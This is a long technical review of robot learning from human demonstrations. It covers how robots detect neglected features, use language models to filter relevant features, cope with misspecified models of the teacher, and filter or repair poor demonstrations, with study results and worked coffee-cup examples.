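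Merker and colleagues argue that only the explanation justifies the weighting, because without it the robot can't identify which feature the person had in mind. This is reasonable, but it means the explanation may mainly help the robot interpret the new demonstrations. The evidence that it improves the demonstrations themselves is much weaker.

After the explanation, people became less consistent about the features the robot hadn't named, as you would expect if they were concentrating on the named one. But they also disagreed more about the named feature. In the laptop task, the average clearance score hardly changed (0.378 without guidance and 0.380 with the explanation), while the standard deviation between people rose from 0.062 to 0.137. According to the researchers, some participants thought the robot wanted to see a safe working distance and went closer than before, while others thought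 they should stay as far away as possible. If a robot pooled demonstrations from several people, they could seem to neglect the laptop even more after the explanation than before.

The study also didn't test whether variance reveals what a real person has neglected, because the researchers supplied the right feature for the robot to name. If the robot named the wrong feature, people would concentrate on something they had already taught well, and the weighting would discount whatever else they showed. The researchers also told everyone to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics, so no participant was meant to be indifferent to the laptop. The study therefore can't show whether asking for new demonstrations separates indifference from inattention.

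### Asking people to choose

Someone who struggled to control the laptop distance the first time may struggle again. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up from October, have the robot show two paths and ask which one the person prefers. The probability of choosing path A over path B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βᵢθᵢ(Φᵢ(A) − Φᵢ(B))))

Suppose the paths differ only in laptop clearance, by 0.5, and the person answers with β = 5. They will choose the path with more clearance 92% of the time if their laptop weight is 1, 62% of the time if it is 0.2, and half the time if they don't care at all. Ten such answers would usually distinguish someone who cares a lot from someone who doesn't, as long as the person compares the clearances carefully.

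Before asking anything, the robot keeps its beliefs from the demonstrations about the features the person taught well, discards those about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the question it expects to learn the most from, usually a comparison of two paths that differ in the neglected feature. In simulations, this improved the learned reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with a robot that began with everything it had learned from the demonstrations.

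A robot that discards its beliefs about a neglected feature can misidentify which feature was neglected. If the person taught height above the table well but the robot concludes that they neglected it, the robot loses a good estimate and has to recover it by asking questions.

In another study with 12 people, editing the beliefs and naming the neglected feature each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and doing both worked best. Naming the feature also reduced workload from about 25 to 17 out of 100. Merker and colleagues compared the ratings with those from their earlier study, in which people guided the real arm. Answering questions was much less physically demanding (3.8 compared with 31.7), but the difference in overall workload wasn't significant.

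The demonstrations in the follow-up came from a simulated teacher with a β of zero for one feature, not from the participants. The researchers again told the robot which feature that was, and they told participants the same kind of objectives as before. The study therefore shows that people can supply the missing information about a known feature by choosing between paths, but it still doesn't test whether the robot can identify which feature a real person's teaching leaves out.

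When simulated teachers had neglected only one feature, naming it helped for the first few questions, but then the learned reward got worse. The answers kept increasing the weight on the laptop feature without showing how much uprightness the teacher would give up for more clearance. One participant had the same difficulty and wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

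The questions also make indifference hard to express. The robot asked people to focus on the laptop and gave them a button for each of two paths, but no way to say that the distance didn't matter. In the May paper, Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first name the feature and ask whether the person cares about it. This would address the ambiguity much more directly, but they haven't tested it.

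### Letting a language model decide what matters

A robot can avoid some questions by having a language model guess which features are relevant. Merker and colleagues use GPT-5.2 to remove irrelevant features before the robot looks at variance. They ask the model whether a "typical human" would expect ignoring the feature to cause a clearly undesirable outcome, and tell it to reject any feature it is unsure about. Without this filter, the robot would keep asking about features like the cup's distance from an apple on the table, which varies because nobody cares about it.

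The filter can also remove something that this particular person cares about. Suppose someone always keeps the cup 40 cm from a fragile bowl. The robot's method treats such consistency as good evidence of attention, but the robot never examines the bowl if the model has already rejected it. The more cautious follow-up queries the model ten times about each feature. The more often the model labels a feature irrelevant, the more firmly the robot assumes that its weight is near zero. People's later choices between paths can overturn this assumption, except when the robot tells them to focus on the laptop. It then interprets their choices as though the bowl had no influence on them.

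In Masked IRL, a language model predicts from the person's instruction which of the 19 numbers describing the scene to the robot are relevant. Hwang and colleagues measured how often it marked irrelevant numbers or missed relevant ones.

| Instruction | Share of the marked numbers that mattered | Share of the numbers that mattered that the model marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.9% | 100% |
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
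| Vague, then clarified using a demonstration | 70.5% | 88.2% |

With clear instructions, the model included some irrelevant numbers but didn't leave out any important ones. With vague instructions, nearly half the numbers it marked were irrelevant. Comparing the demonstration with the shortest path helped it narrow the list, but it also left out slightly more of the relevant numbers. The clarified instructions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time, even though each test involved only one preference about one object.

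Leaving out a relevant number is usually worse than including an irrelevant one, because the robot can learn from more demonstrations that the extra number doesn't matter. When Hwang and colleagues deleted the rejected numbers instead of only penalising the robot for relying on them, the robot learned poorly, especially as it received more demonstrations.

On a real arm, the method had 44.8% less regret than one that simply gave the instruction to the reward model, and 59.4% less when the researchers supplied the correct list of relevant numbers. Two experts guided the arm through all 1,200 demonstrations, so these results don't show how well the method handles inattentive beginners.

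A busy teacher could easily leave the laptop out of the instruction for the same reason they left it out of the demonstration. If they say only "keep the cup upright", the language model is likely to mark the laptop as irrelevant, and training then penalizes the robot for taking it into account. Strong evidence from the demonstrations could overcome this penalty, but distances of 12, 35, 20 and 48 cm provide very little. MIT's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* suggests that the method can help with important things people don't mention, such as not bumping into a laptop. This is more plausible when the person clearly steered around the laptop than when they neglected it in both words and movement.

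Peng and colleagues designed their system for preferences that the instruction leaves out. When two demonstrations differ for no stated reason, a language model proposes hidden preferences, such as avoiding electronics, and estimates how likely each one is. If one is clearly the most likely, the robot adopts it. If several are about equally likely, the robot asks the person to explain. Asking therefore depends on the model's confidence, and because most people protect their laptops, the model may confidently attribute that preference to someone who doesn't have it.

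## What follows when the robot's model of the teacher is wrong?

A robot with the right features and plenty of demonstrations can still learn the wrong objective if it misjudges how the teacher behaves. It may be wrong about how evenly the person paid attention, which movements they were able to make, or whether they were exaggerating to make a point. Researchers have studied these mistakes mainly with proofs, simulations, computer games and joysticks, so most of the evidence applies only indirectly to someone guiding a robot arm by hand.

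### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose a person wants the robot to carry the coffee 5 cm above the table. Each height they demonstrate is

demonstrated height = intended height + b + e

where b is the same every time and e varies randomly around zero. If b is zero and e is typically 4 cm, the average of 16 demonstrations is typically off by about 1 cm, and the average of 100 by 0.4 cm. But suppose the person holds the gripper from below, and their hand meets the table when the cup is still 15 cm up. Then b is 10 cm, and the average settles at 15 cm, however many demonstrations they give.

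*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) addresses the random part of a teacher's error by treating each recorded action as the one the person meant plus an error. The method lets the robot replace a recorded action with any other within a distance Δ, then looks for a policy that acts consistently while staying close to what the person showed. A larger Δ gives a simpler policy that may stray further from the demonstrations, and Sagheb and Losey recommend a larger Δ for inexperienced teachers. They used data from 20 people in tests that included a real arm playing air hockey, and report that their method learned better policies than existing methods did.

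This should work well when errors make the demonstrations disagree. Heights of 13, 15 and 17 cm would move closer together, but nothing in the data would move them towards 5 cm.

### Movements the teacher couldn't make

To recover the 5 cm, the robot must account for what else the person could have done. The noisily rational model compares a demonstration with a list of alternatives, called the choice set. Suppose the robot considers three possible target heights, all equally likely at first, and the reward falls by one point for every 5 cm between the cup and the target. The robot uses β = 1 and sees one demonstration at 15 cm.

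| Target height | Probability if the person could choose 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm | Probability if they could choose only 15, 20 or 25 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 13% | 47% |
| 15 cm | 74% | 47% |
| 25 cm | 13% | 6% |

After ten such demonstrations, a robot that assumes the person could have chosen any height is almost certain that they want 15 cm. A robot that accounts for the limit rules out 25 cm but can't tell whether the target is 5 or 15 cm, because a person with either target would hold the cup as low as they could.

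If the reward includes a weight on height but no target height, a robot that knows about the limit will infer that lower is better. That is the right direction, but the robot may then carry the cup lower than 5 cm.

### Assuming the person could do less

A robot rarely has a list of what a particular person can do. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, argue that it should err towards underestimating the person's abilities. In their example, someone steering an assistive arm with a joystick wants to keep a cup upright but can't avoid spilling at least 75% of the coffee. If the robot assumes the person could have spilled any amount, most of the alternatives would have spilled less, so it infers that they wanted to spill the coffee.

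The proofs assume a perfectly rational teacher, so an objective remains possible only if no movement in the choice set achieves it better than the demonstration does. Adding movements to the set can therefore only eliminate objectives, and removing movements can only bring some back. In the worst case, a robot that overestimates what the person can demonstrate becomes certain of the wrong objective. A robot that underestimates it may end up with only the demonstration in its set, and then it learns nothing because every objective remains possible.

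People who are trying to teach well rarely show their worst movements, so a robot that waits for a person to reveal their limits may never see them. If someone can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and β is 5, the chance that they flip it even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

Jonnavittula and Losey instead build the choice set from the demonstrations themselves, adding altered versions of each one. Some are small random deformations of the path. The others come from finding joystick commands U that minimise one of these two quantities:

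‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ‖U‖₁²

‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ·Σ‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖²

Here ξ is the demonstration, g(U) is the movement the commands would produce, and λ sets how much simplicity matters. Minimising the first quantity gives a similar movement that takes less steering, and minimising the second gives one with fewer changes of command. These easier movements usually tilt the cup more. Compared with them, a demonstration that spills some coffee looks like an attempt to keep the cup upright, and the robot can then plan a path that spills none.

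Ten students at Virginia Tech tested the method by steering a real seven-joint Franka arm with a two-axis joystick. The researchers deliberately limited what people could demonstrate. In one task, people could move the gripper but not turn it around an obstacle. In another, the researchers added noise to the arm's motion while people tried to stack a marker. In a third, moving the arm across the table also tilted the coffee. After three to five demonstrations of each task, the new method recovered the intended weights more accurately and with less regret than a robot that assumed people could demonstrate anything. It also did better than one that compared the demonstrations only with random deformations. Participants rated it significantly higher than both (p < 0.01).

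Participants in the study controlled the arm with a joystick instead of holding it. To use the method with physical guidance, the robot would need to measure the forces from the person's hand, which are hard to separate from contact forces. The method also assumes that extra effort serves the person's goal. If someone strains to hold a heavy arm up, the easier alternatives the robot generates will be lower, and it may infer that the person wanted the cup high when they were only trying not to drop it. Jonnavittula and Losey also note that the settings for generating alternatives need tuning, possibly for each environment.

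### Which wrong options do the most harm?

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, recommend making the robot's choice set large, which looks like the opposite advice. They simulated a person demonstrating routes past lava to a goal in four 20 × 20 grids. The robot's choice set differed from the person's in one of five ways, with 24 trials of each. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that had the correct choice set.

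| Robot's choice set | Can the person make the best movement? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person lacks | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person lacks | No | 0.228 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most of these mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large regrets, including one of 24.7.

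A robot can infer the opposite of what a person wants if it is wrong about which paths they could have demonstrated. Suppose someone guiding a robot that carries a coffee cup wants the cup far from a laptop but can manage a clearance of only 10 or 15 cm, so they choose 15. The robot considers two possible objectives, one that gains a point for every 10 cm further from the laptop and one that gains a point for every 10 cm closer. If it assumes the options were 15, 30 and 45 cm, the person seems to have chosen the closest path available. With β = 1, the robot then gives a 95% probability to their wanting the cup near the laptop. Adding the 10 cm path to the assumed options lowers this only to 90%. With the correct options of 10 and 15 cm, it falls to 38%.

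Freedman and colleagues recommend a large set because it is more likely to include the person's poor options, which makes the disasters in the last row less likely. But when a physical limit prevents the person from making the best movement, a large set still does more harm than one containing only movements the person could make. A set built as Jonnavittula and Losey intend belongs in the first row, because it always includes the demonstration and ideally contains only movements the person could make. If the person can't make some of the altered movements, the robot loses that protection.

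A robot that underestimates a person's options can become either cautious or overconfident. In Jonnavittula and Losey's proofs it becomes cautious, but when Freedman and colleagues ran simulations, leaving out options tended to make the robot overconfident if the best movement was available to the person. The proofs don't cover this case because Freedman and colleagues gave the robot a noisily rational model and drew the choice sets at random. Jonnavittula and Losey did find the expected caution in their own simulations with noisy teachers, whose limits were more realistic, such as slow reactions.

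### When people exaggerate on purpose

A person may also demonstrate something other than their ideal movement because they are trying to teach. They might move the cup 50 cm clear of the laptop to emphasize that the robot should keep its distance, although they would be happy with 30 cm.

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) compared people demonstrating a task with people just doing it. They ran two online experiments, each with 60 people moving through a grid. In the first, the grid had three possible goals. Some participants earned a bonus for reaching the right one, and others for how well a partner did after seeing their route. On average, those showing a partner the route took a path that helped rule out the other goals on 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task.

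In the second experiment, some tile colours were safe and others cost points. People showing the task took detours across the safe colours and sometimes went back and forth over them. They revisited squares an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for people just doing the task. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned the tiles' values more accurately from the routes of people showing the task, even though it did not model them as teaching. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that pauses and repetitions can also carry meaning in a demonstration.

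Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether the robot should allow for this kind of teaching. They compare a literal robot, which assumes that people just do the task well, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes that people choose demonstrations to inform a literal robot. In their example, a robot sees someone walk on the pavement and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person who is just walking uses the pavement half the time, while a person who is teaching always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed. Starting from even odds, the literal robot concludes that there is a 67% chance that the grass is off limits, and the pedagogic robot is certain of it. If the person was just walking, the pedagogic robot is far too confident.

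They prove that this imbalance is general. Let U be how well the person and the robot do together:

U(teaching person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

A literal robot, which assumes that the person isn't teaching, does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching, because the teacher adapts their behaviour to help it. When the person isn't teaching, no other robot can do better than the literal one. Wrongly assuming that someone is teaching is therefore at least as bad as wrongly assuming that they aren't.

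The proof assumes that the literal robot learns at least as much when people try to teach it as when they don't. But a beginner who swings a heavy robot arm wide to teach the robot about the laptop may tip the cup, and the robot could then learn less than it would have from an ordinary movement.

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the routes from the tile experiment. The literal robot identified the rewards more accurately even when people were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't significant. One reason may be that people asked to teach don't all do it as the model describes. The teaching model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the gap, so people must also have differed from the model in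 other ways.

### What behaviour can't reveal

The robot can't learn both the objective and the person's limits and habits from demonstrations alone. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any reward can fit the same behaviour unless the robot assumes something about how the person plans, and that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't remove the need for that assumption.

Some of the simplest explanations are absurd. Someone who always carries the cup at 15 cm might

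- want nothing and move out of habit
- want to make exactly the movements they made, and succeed every time
- want to avoid exactly those movements, and fail every time.

A short program can turn a complete description of the person's behaviour into any of these explanations. A sensible account, in which the person wants 5 cm but can't get their hand any lower, also has to describe their limits and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes the account longer, since even people's judgements of what counts as a bias vary with their culture and with how someone asks the question.

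If the robot can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its regret under some reward function will be at least half the maximum possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the robot needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what people want or how they plan that don't come from observing people's behavior. People must share some of these, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. With a robot arm, a test could supply some of the missing information. If the robot asks someone to hold the cup as low as they can, it already has a good idea of their goal, so it can learn about their reach from the height they manage, such as 15 cm.

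### Learning how a person errs

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, use the same idea to learn a person's biases from data. They assume that the person plans the same way across similar tasks and that the robot already knows the reward for some of them. On those tasks, they train a neural network to predict the person's actions from the reward and the surroundings. They then keep the network fixed and, for each remaining task, search for the reward that makes the network predict what the person did.

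Another version doesn't need known goals but assumes the person is close to optimal. It starts with a network trained to plan well, then adjusts the network and the rewards together. Shah and colleagues tested both versions in small grids on 12 kinds of simulated teacher, including short-sighted, overconfident and noisy ones.

| How the robot models the teacher | Average share of the possible reward |
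|---|---|
| Learns the biases, with some goals known | 89.5% |
| Learns the biases, starting from good planning | 86.4% |
| Assumes the teacher is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Assumes the teacher is optimal | 67.0% |
| Learns the biases with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

The last row fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The other rows favour learning the biases, but all five methods used a neural network that plans only approximately. For an optimal teacher, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the score to 98.1%, while the version that learned from known goals scored 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy hurts performance more than learning the biases helps. Their full results are less discouraging, because the exact planner did very badly with several of the noisy teachers and averaged only 71.9% across all 12.

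The amount of data is a bigger obstacle for someone teaching a robot arm. Each experiment used 8,000 examples, each specifying what the teacher would do from every position in a grid. Nobody will guide an arm thousands of times to teach it their habits. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is also doubtful when errors come from physical limits, since a person's reach matters on a wide table but not on a narrow one.

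A bias can even be useful if the robot knows about it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person near a hole with a possible reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the robot learns nothing about which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference to a robot that knows about the optimism.

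### How accurate does the model have to be?

No model of a teacher will be exactly right, and even small errors in the model can cause large errors in the learned reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any model with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible teacher who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but for whom the inferred reward weights are badly wrong.

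The proof works by changing the teacher's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. Real people are unlikely to behave like this. Someone who is likely to pass 20 cm from the laptop is about as likely to pass at 20.1 cm.

Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a weight increases, an action that has started to become less likely can't become more likely again, and the logarithm of its probability has to curve downwards by at least some amount c. Then

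average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × model error

The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the situations the person encounters. If c is 0.5 and the model error is 0.1, the average squared error is at most 0.4, and halving the model error halves this limit.

The limit doesn't cover the person whose hand meets the table. They make the same movement whether they want the cup at 5, 10 or 15 cm, so the probability of that movement is constant across the range and no positive c will work. Hong and colleagues also assume that the demonstrations identify a single best reward, and these don't.

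The researchers tested their theory in grids and in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They trained a policy to imitate ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The algorithm had to infer the pad's location from this policy's behaviour. Its estimate improved steadily as the researchers changed its model of the player from near-perfect play towards the imitation of real people. This is encouraging evidence that modelling real human errors more accurately can improve what a robot infers, but the algorithm had only one number to learn, and the players were pressing keys instead of guiding a robot arm.

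A more accurate model also doesn't guarantee a better estimate every time, because it lowers the upper bound on the error, and the actual error can still rise below that bound. Milli and Dragan give a small example, adapted here to the coffee task. Nine people each give one demonstration. Of the three who care about the laptop, two take a wide path and one takes a middle path. Of the six who don't care, two take the middle path and four take a close one. One model matches these proportions exactly. Another wrongly expects people who don't care to take the middle path twice as often as the close one.

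When the robot sees a middle path, it uses its model of the teacher to estimate whether the person cares. With the accurate model, it considers both possibilities equally likely. With the inaccurate model, it considers it twice as likely that the person doesn't care as that they do, which is correct for this group, since two of the three middle paths came from people who didn't. The inaccurate model's error happens to cancel the robot's mistaken assumption that the two kinds of people are equally common. Researchers who test a model of teachers only by how well it predicts their movements could therefore choose the model that is worse at recovering what people want.

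## Can bad demonstrations be found and repaired after they are recorded?

Instead of modelling the teacher more accurately, a designer can remove recorded demonstrations that would harm the robot's learning or alter the ones that contain mistakes. Sometimes this is the only option. Sagheb and Losey point out that an expert might have to review thousands of demonstrations to find the ones to replace, and that recording new ones may not be feasible when the teachers worked remotely.

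Some methods for finding and repairing bad demonstrations use only the recorded movements. Others also need information about who gave each demonstration, how a trained robot performs, or what the person thinks of the result.

### Training on the demonstrations to score them

The most direct way to judge a set of demonstrations is to train a robot on it. In 2022, Sakr and colleagues did this with demonstrations from their 27 participants, who guided one arm of a PR2 robot to press buttons on a cardboard box. The arm could easily reach one face of the box, but had to go around it in a tight space to reach the other. Participants pressed nine buttons on each face, three times per session, in two sessions on different days.

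The researchers trained a statistical model of the movement on each round of nine demonstrations and calculated what percentage of the nine buttons the arm would reach without hitting itself or the box. Twelve people averaged more than 80% on both faces in the first session, which the researchers counted as high quality. The other 15 averaged 60% in the first session and 86% in the second. Only six of those 12 reported any experience with robots, as did four of the other 15.

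The researchers also tested each model on 49 new positions per face. Success on the demonstrated buttons correlated strongly with success on the new positions (0.85), so a quick test on the demonstrated buttons is a good guide to how a model will do elsewhere. The researchers chose the 80% threshold after seeing that people's scores fell into two clusters, so the gap between the groups partly reflects that choice.

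The score also applies to a whole round, so if the robot reaches only four buttons, the score doesn't identify which of the nine demonstrations caused the problem. Sakr and colleagues suggest leaving out everyone's first demonstrations, whatever their stated experience, because even people who adapted quickly did worse in their first round.

### Measuring consistency before training

A designer would save time by spotting a poor set of demonstrations before training anything. Sakr, Van der Loos and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Matters*, look for signs of quality in the movement itself. They calculate ten measures for each demonstration:

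- the length of the hand's path, how far the hand rotates, and how far the joints turn
- jerk, or how abruptly the acceleration changes, for the hand and for the joints
- the curvature of the path and the effort in the joints
- the distance from the joints' limits, and how freely the arm can move from each position
- how early an observer could guess which target the arm is heading for.

A good value for each measure depends on the task, since a path around a box has to be longer than a straight one. The researchers therefore use the range of each measure within a set, which is its highest value minus its lowest. The K-means algorithm then sorts the sets into two groups, putting sets with similar ranges together. One group had smaller ranges on most measures, and the researchers called it consistent.

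In the first of two user studies, 24 people guided the PR2 to the buttons on the harder face of the box, giving 27 demonstrations in each of two sessions. In the second, 30 people guided a UR5 arm to pick up a sealed bottle of liquid, carry it past an obstacle and put it down without letting the liquid reach a line marked 2 cm above its surface. They gave 16 demonstrations before a practice period and 16 after it. A third of them had never physically interacted with a robot.

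| Average success of the trained models | Consistent sets | Inconsistent sets |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons, demonstrated positions | 76% | 24% |
| Buttons, new positions | 63% | 22% |
| Bottle, demonstrated positions | 79% | 25% |
| Bottle, new positions | 81% | 49% |

All four differences are large and statistically significant, but consistency may not be their cause. The inconsistent sets also tended to have longer paths and more jerk, and first rounds were more likely than later ones to be inconsistent. Both the inconsistency and the poor movement could come from people still struggling with the arm.

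The bottle results also follow partly from how the task was scored. For a successful pickup, half of the possible score depended on how smooth and level the trained model's movement was. Jerky demonstrations can therefore lower the score even when the robot picks up the bottle and puts it in the right place.

The paper reports that the measures predict 70% of task success in the button study and 89% in the bottle study. These figures are the share of the variation in success that a statistical model accounted for, not how often its predictions were right. The button model had 25 terms and was fitted to 144 sets of demonstrations. A standard adjustment for the number of terms lowers its figure to 64%. A test on new teachers would be more convincing.

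Ranges can be misleading too. If nine demonstrations have hand paths of 80 to 85 cm and a tenth has one of 140 cm, the range jumps from 5 to 60 cm, and the set may be classed as inconsistent even though nine of its demonstrations are good. Two coffee paths that pass the laptop on opposite sides can be equally long and smooth. The joint measures might detect the difference, but if they didn't, the set would look consistent even though a policy that averages the two paths would head for the laptop.

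Both studies compared models trained on sets of demonstrations from different people. The researchers didn't remove the worst demonstrations from a mixed set and retrain, so their results are better evidence that consistency can predict quality than that filtering for consistency improves a robot.

### Estimating each teacher's skill

If several people taught the robot, the designer can rate the teachers instead of the demonstrations. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues do this in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), where a single calculation learns the policy and the teachers' skill together. For a task with n possible actions, the idea in simplified notation is

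P(action | situation, teacher i) = ρᵢ·π(action | situation) + (1 − ρᵢ)/n

Here π is the policy all the teachers are trying to show, and ρᵢ is teacher i's expertise. An expertise of 1 means the teacher follows the shared policy, and 0 means they act at random. Training adjusts the policy and the expertise values together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

Suppose the shared policy always takes the coffee around the laptop. A teacher who goes around nine times in ten has an expertise of 0.8, since 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9. One who goes around half the time has an expertise of zero. Because expertise can vary with the situation, the robot can ignore the second teacher's route past the laptop and still learn from how they put the cup down.

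Beliaev and Pedarsani extended the idea to inverse reinforcement learning in a paper published in 2025. Each teacher gets their own β, for random errors, and their own bias bᵢ, for systematic ones:

P(movement | teacher i) ∝ exp(βᵢ·(θ + bᵢ)·Φ)

This matches people's errors better than using a single β for everyone. A person who always pulls the cup towards their own body can have a high β and a large bias, while someone with shaky hands has a low β and little bias.

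The robot can only find a bias by comparing teachers, though. If three teachers stand on the same side of the table and all pull the cup the same way, the recordings fit equally well whether that pull is assigned to the shared weights θ or to each teacher's bias b. With a single teacher, the robot can only estimate the sum of θ and b, and many household robots will have only one or two teachers.

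### Keeping predictable demonstrations

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score individual demonstrations without knowing who gave them. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) measures how varied the actions are overall, and H(A | S) measures how uncertain the action is once the situation is known. Good demonstrations should contain a variety of actions, but each action should be easy to predict from the situation.

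Suppose the laptop is on the left of the table half the time and on the right the other half. A teacher who always steers the cup to the free side gives one bit of mutual information. A teacher who picks a side at random gives zero, because their choice doesn't depend on where the laptop is. A teacher who always steers right also gives zero, because their actions never vary. A teacher who picks the free side 90% of the time gives about 0.53 bits.

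Real recordings contain images and continuous movements, so the researchers first compress them into short lists of numbers. They then estimate each moment's contribution by counting similar moments in the data, and average these contributions over each demonstration. They remove whole demonstrations instead of single moments because essential steps can be hard to predict, such as closing the gripper, which even skilled operators time differently.

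Hejna and colleagues used 60 demonstrations of a real Franka arm putting a pen in a cup and 80 of it loading a dish rack. Operators had deliberately made mistakes in half of them, such as dropping the object or taking a long detour. In both tasks, with 15 test runs per policy, training on the better-scoring half of the demonstrations worked better than training on a random half. In the pen task, training on all of them worked slightly better still. The researchers suggest that this harder task needed more data, even poor data, for the policy to learn to interpret its camera images.

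They also tested the method on sweets-picking demonstrations, some of them from real novices who had taught a two-armed ALOHA robot by moving a matching pair of arms. The filtered data produced better policies than the full set in both tasks, with ten test runs each. This result is more relevant to untrained teachers because nobody had planned the mistakes.

A long pause can raise a demonstration's score because an arm that isn't moving is very predictable, but pauses can make a policy freeze. This weakness in the score matters for beginners. Hejna and colleagues recommend cutting pauses out first and checking that every demonstration completes the task.

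Good teaching can also look unpredictable. For example, a person may slow down when a cup is full, but the camera can't see inside the cup. If most of the recorded cups are half full, the filter may remove the slow demonstrations, which are the ones that show how to avoid a spill.

### Using the robot's successes and failures

A demonstration can look fine to a person and still be hard for a robot to copy. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) use a method called Demo-SCORE to find such demonstrations. They train a policy on all the demonstrations, run it at several stages of training, and record which runs succeed. They then train a small neural network to predict success from the robot's position. They apply this network to every moment of each original demonstration, average the results for each one, and discard any that average below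 a threshold.

The network could easily learn quirks of one policy, so the researchers choose the version of the network that best predicts success in runs from a different stage of training. In simulated tests with a square nut, filtering raised the average success rate from 79.9% to 94.4% with this check, but only to 88.5% without it.

On a real two-armed ALOHA robot, filtering raised success rates by 15 to 40 percentage points across four tasks, averaging almost 30. Each task had 40 to 120 demonstrations, in which the researchers had deliberately used several ways of grasping the objects. The filter tended to remove demonstrations that approached a strawberry from above or held a pen by the edge of its cap. Both methods had worked for the person but often failed when the robot tried them.

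In a fifth task, the robot had to fill a cup with jellybeans after training on 124 crowdsourced demonstrations and 100 from experts. The policy trained on all the demonstrations never completed the task, while the one trained on the filtered set completed it in 20% of attempts. Because the first policy never succeeded, Chen and colleagues had to give it credit for completing individual steps. If a beginner's demonstrations are so poor that the robot can't complete even one step, the filter has no successes to learn from.

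The real-world tests used 100 to 125 runs per task to train the filter. If each run of the coffee task takes 30 seconds, including resetting the table, that is about an hour of work, plus time to clean up after failed runs. In the simulated nut task, fewer than 100 runs were enough.

Someone also has to define success. Suppose success means the cup arrives upright, and the robot manages this in 90% of runs close to the laptop but only 60% of runs with a wide detour. If it tries each equally often, the average is 75%. A filter that uses this average as its threshold will tend to discard the wide detours, the only demonstrations that show what the person wanted near the laptop.

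Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, connect test runs to demonstrations more directly. They ask how the robot's success rate would change if a particular demonstration counted slightly more during training. Retraining the policy for every demonstration would take too long, so they estimate the answer with influence functions, which use the slope and curvature of the training error to predict how a small change in the data would alter the policy:

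influence of a demonstration ≈ average over test runs of (R/H) × (total effect of its steps on the robot's actions)

R is +1 for a successful run and −1 for a failed one, and H is the number of steps in the task. A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful runs more likely, and badly if it made those in failed runs more likely.

Suppose, for example, that the robot succeeds in six runs and fails in four. One demonstration has an average effect of 0.2 on the actions in the successes and 0.1 on those in the failures, so its influence is (6 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.1)/10 = 0.08. Another has effects of 0.1 and 0.3, so its influence is −0.06, which makes it a candidate for removal.

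The method needs runs from only one version of the policy, and it can also pick out which newly recorded demonstrations are worth adding. On simulated robomimic tasks, Agia and colleagues matched the best existing diffusion policies with less than a third of the data. They report similar gains on real robots, where the method also helped identify misleading correlations in the demonstrations, like the one between saucers and full cups. It still relies on someone's definition of success, so it would also favour demonstrations that pass close to the laptop if they spilled less coffee.

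### What a filter can throw away

Suppose a robot has 20 demonstrations of the coffee task. Sixteen take the cup to the left of the laptop and three take it to the right. In the remaining one, the cup drifts towards the laptop and the person brings it back. People hold the gripper from below, so the cup travels 15 cm above the table in all 20 demonstrations, although they would all prefer 5 cm.

The three paths to the right of the laptop are good, but they make the teacher's actions less predictable, so a filter based on mutual information may remove them. A filter based on test runs may also remove them, because the robot has had little practice on that side. A policy trained on the remaining paths will probably work better as long as there is no box to the left of the laptop.

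The recovery is even easier to discard by mistake, because it has a longer path and more jerk than the others, and few similar moments elsewhere in the data. An influence score could reflect its value, but only if the robot drifts in the same way during testing and then recovers. If this happens in one run out of 50, there is a 67% chance that 20 test runs will not include it.

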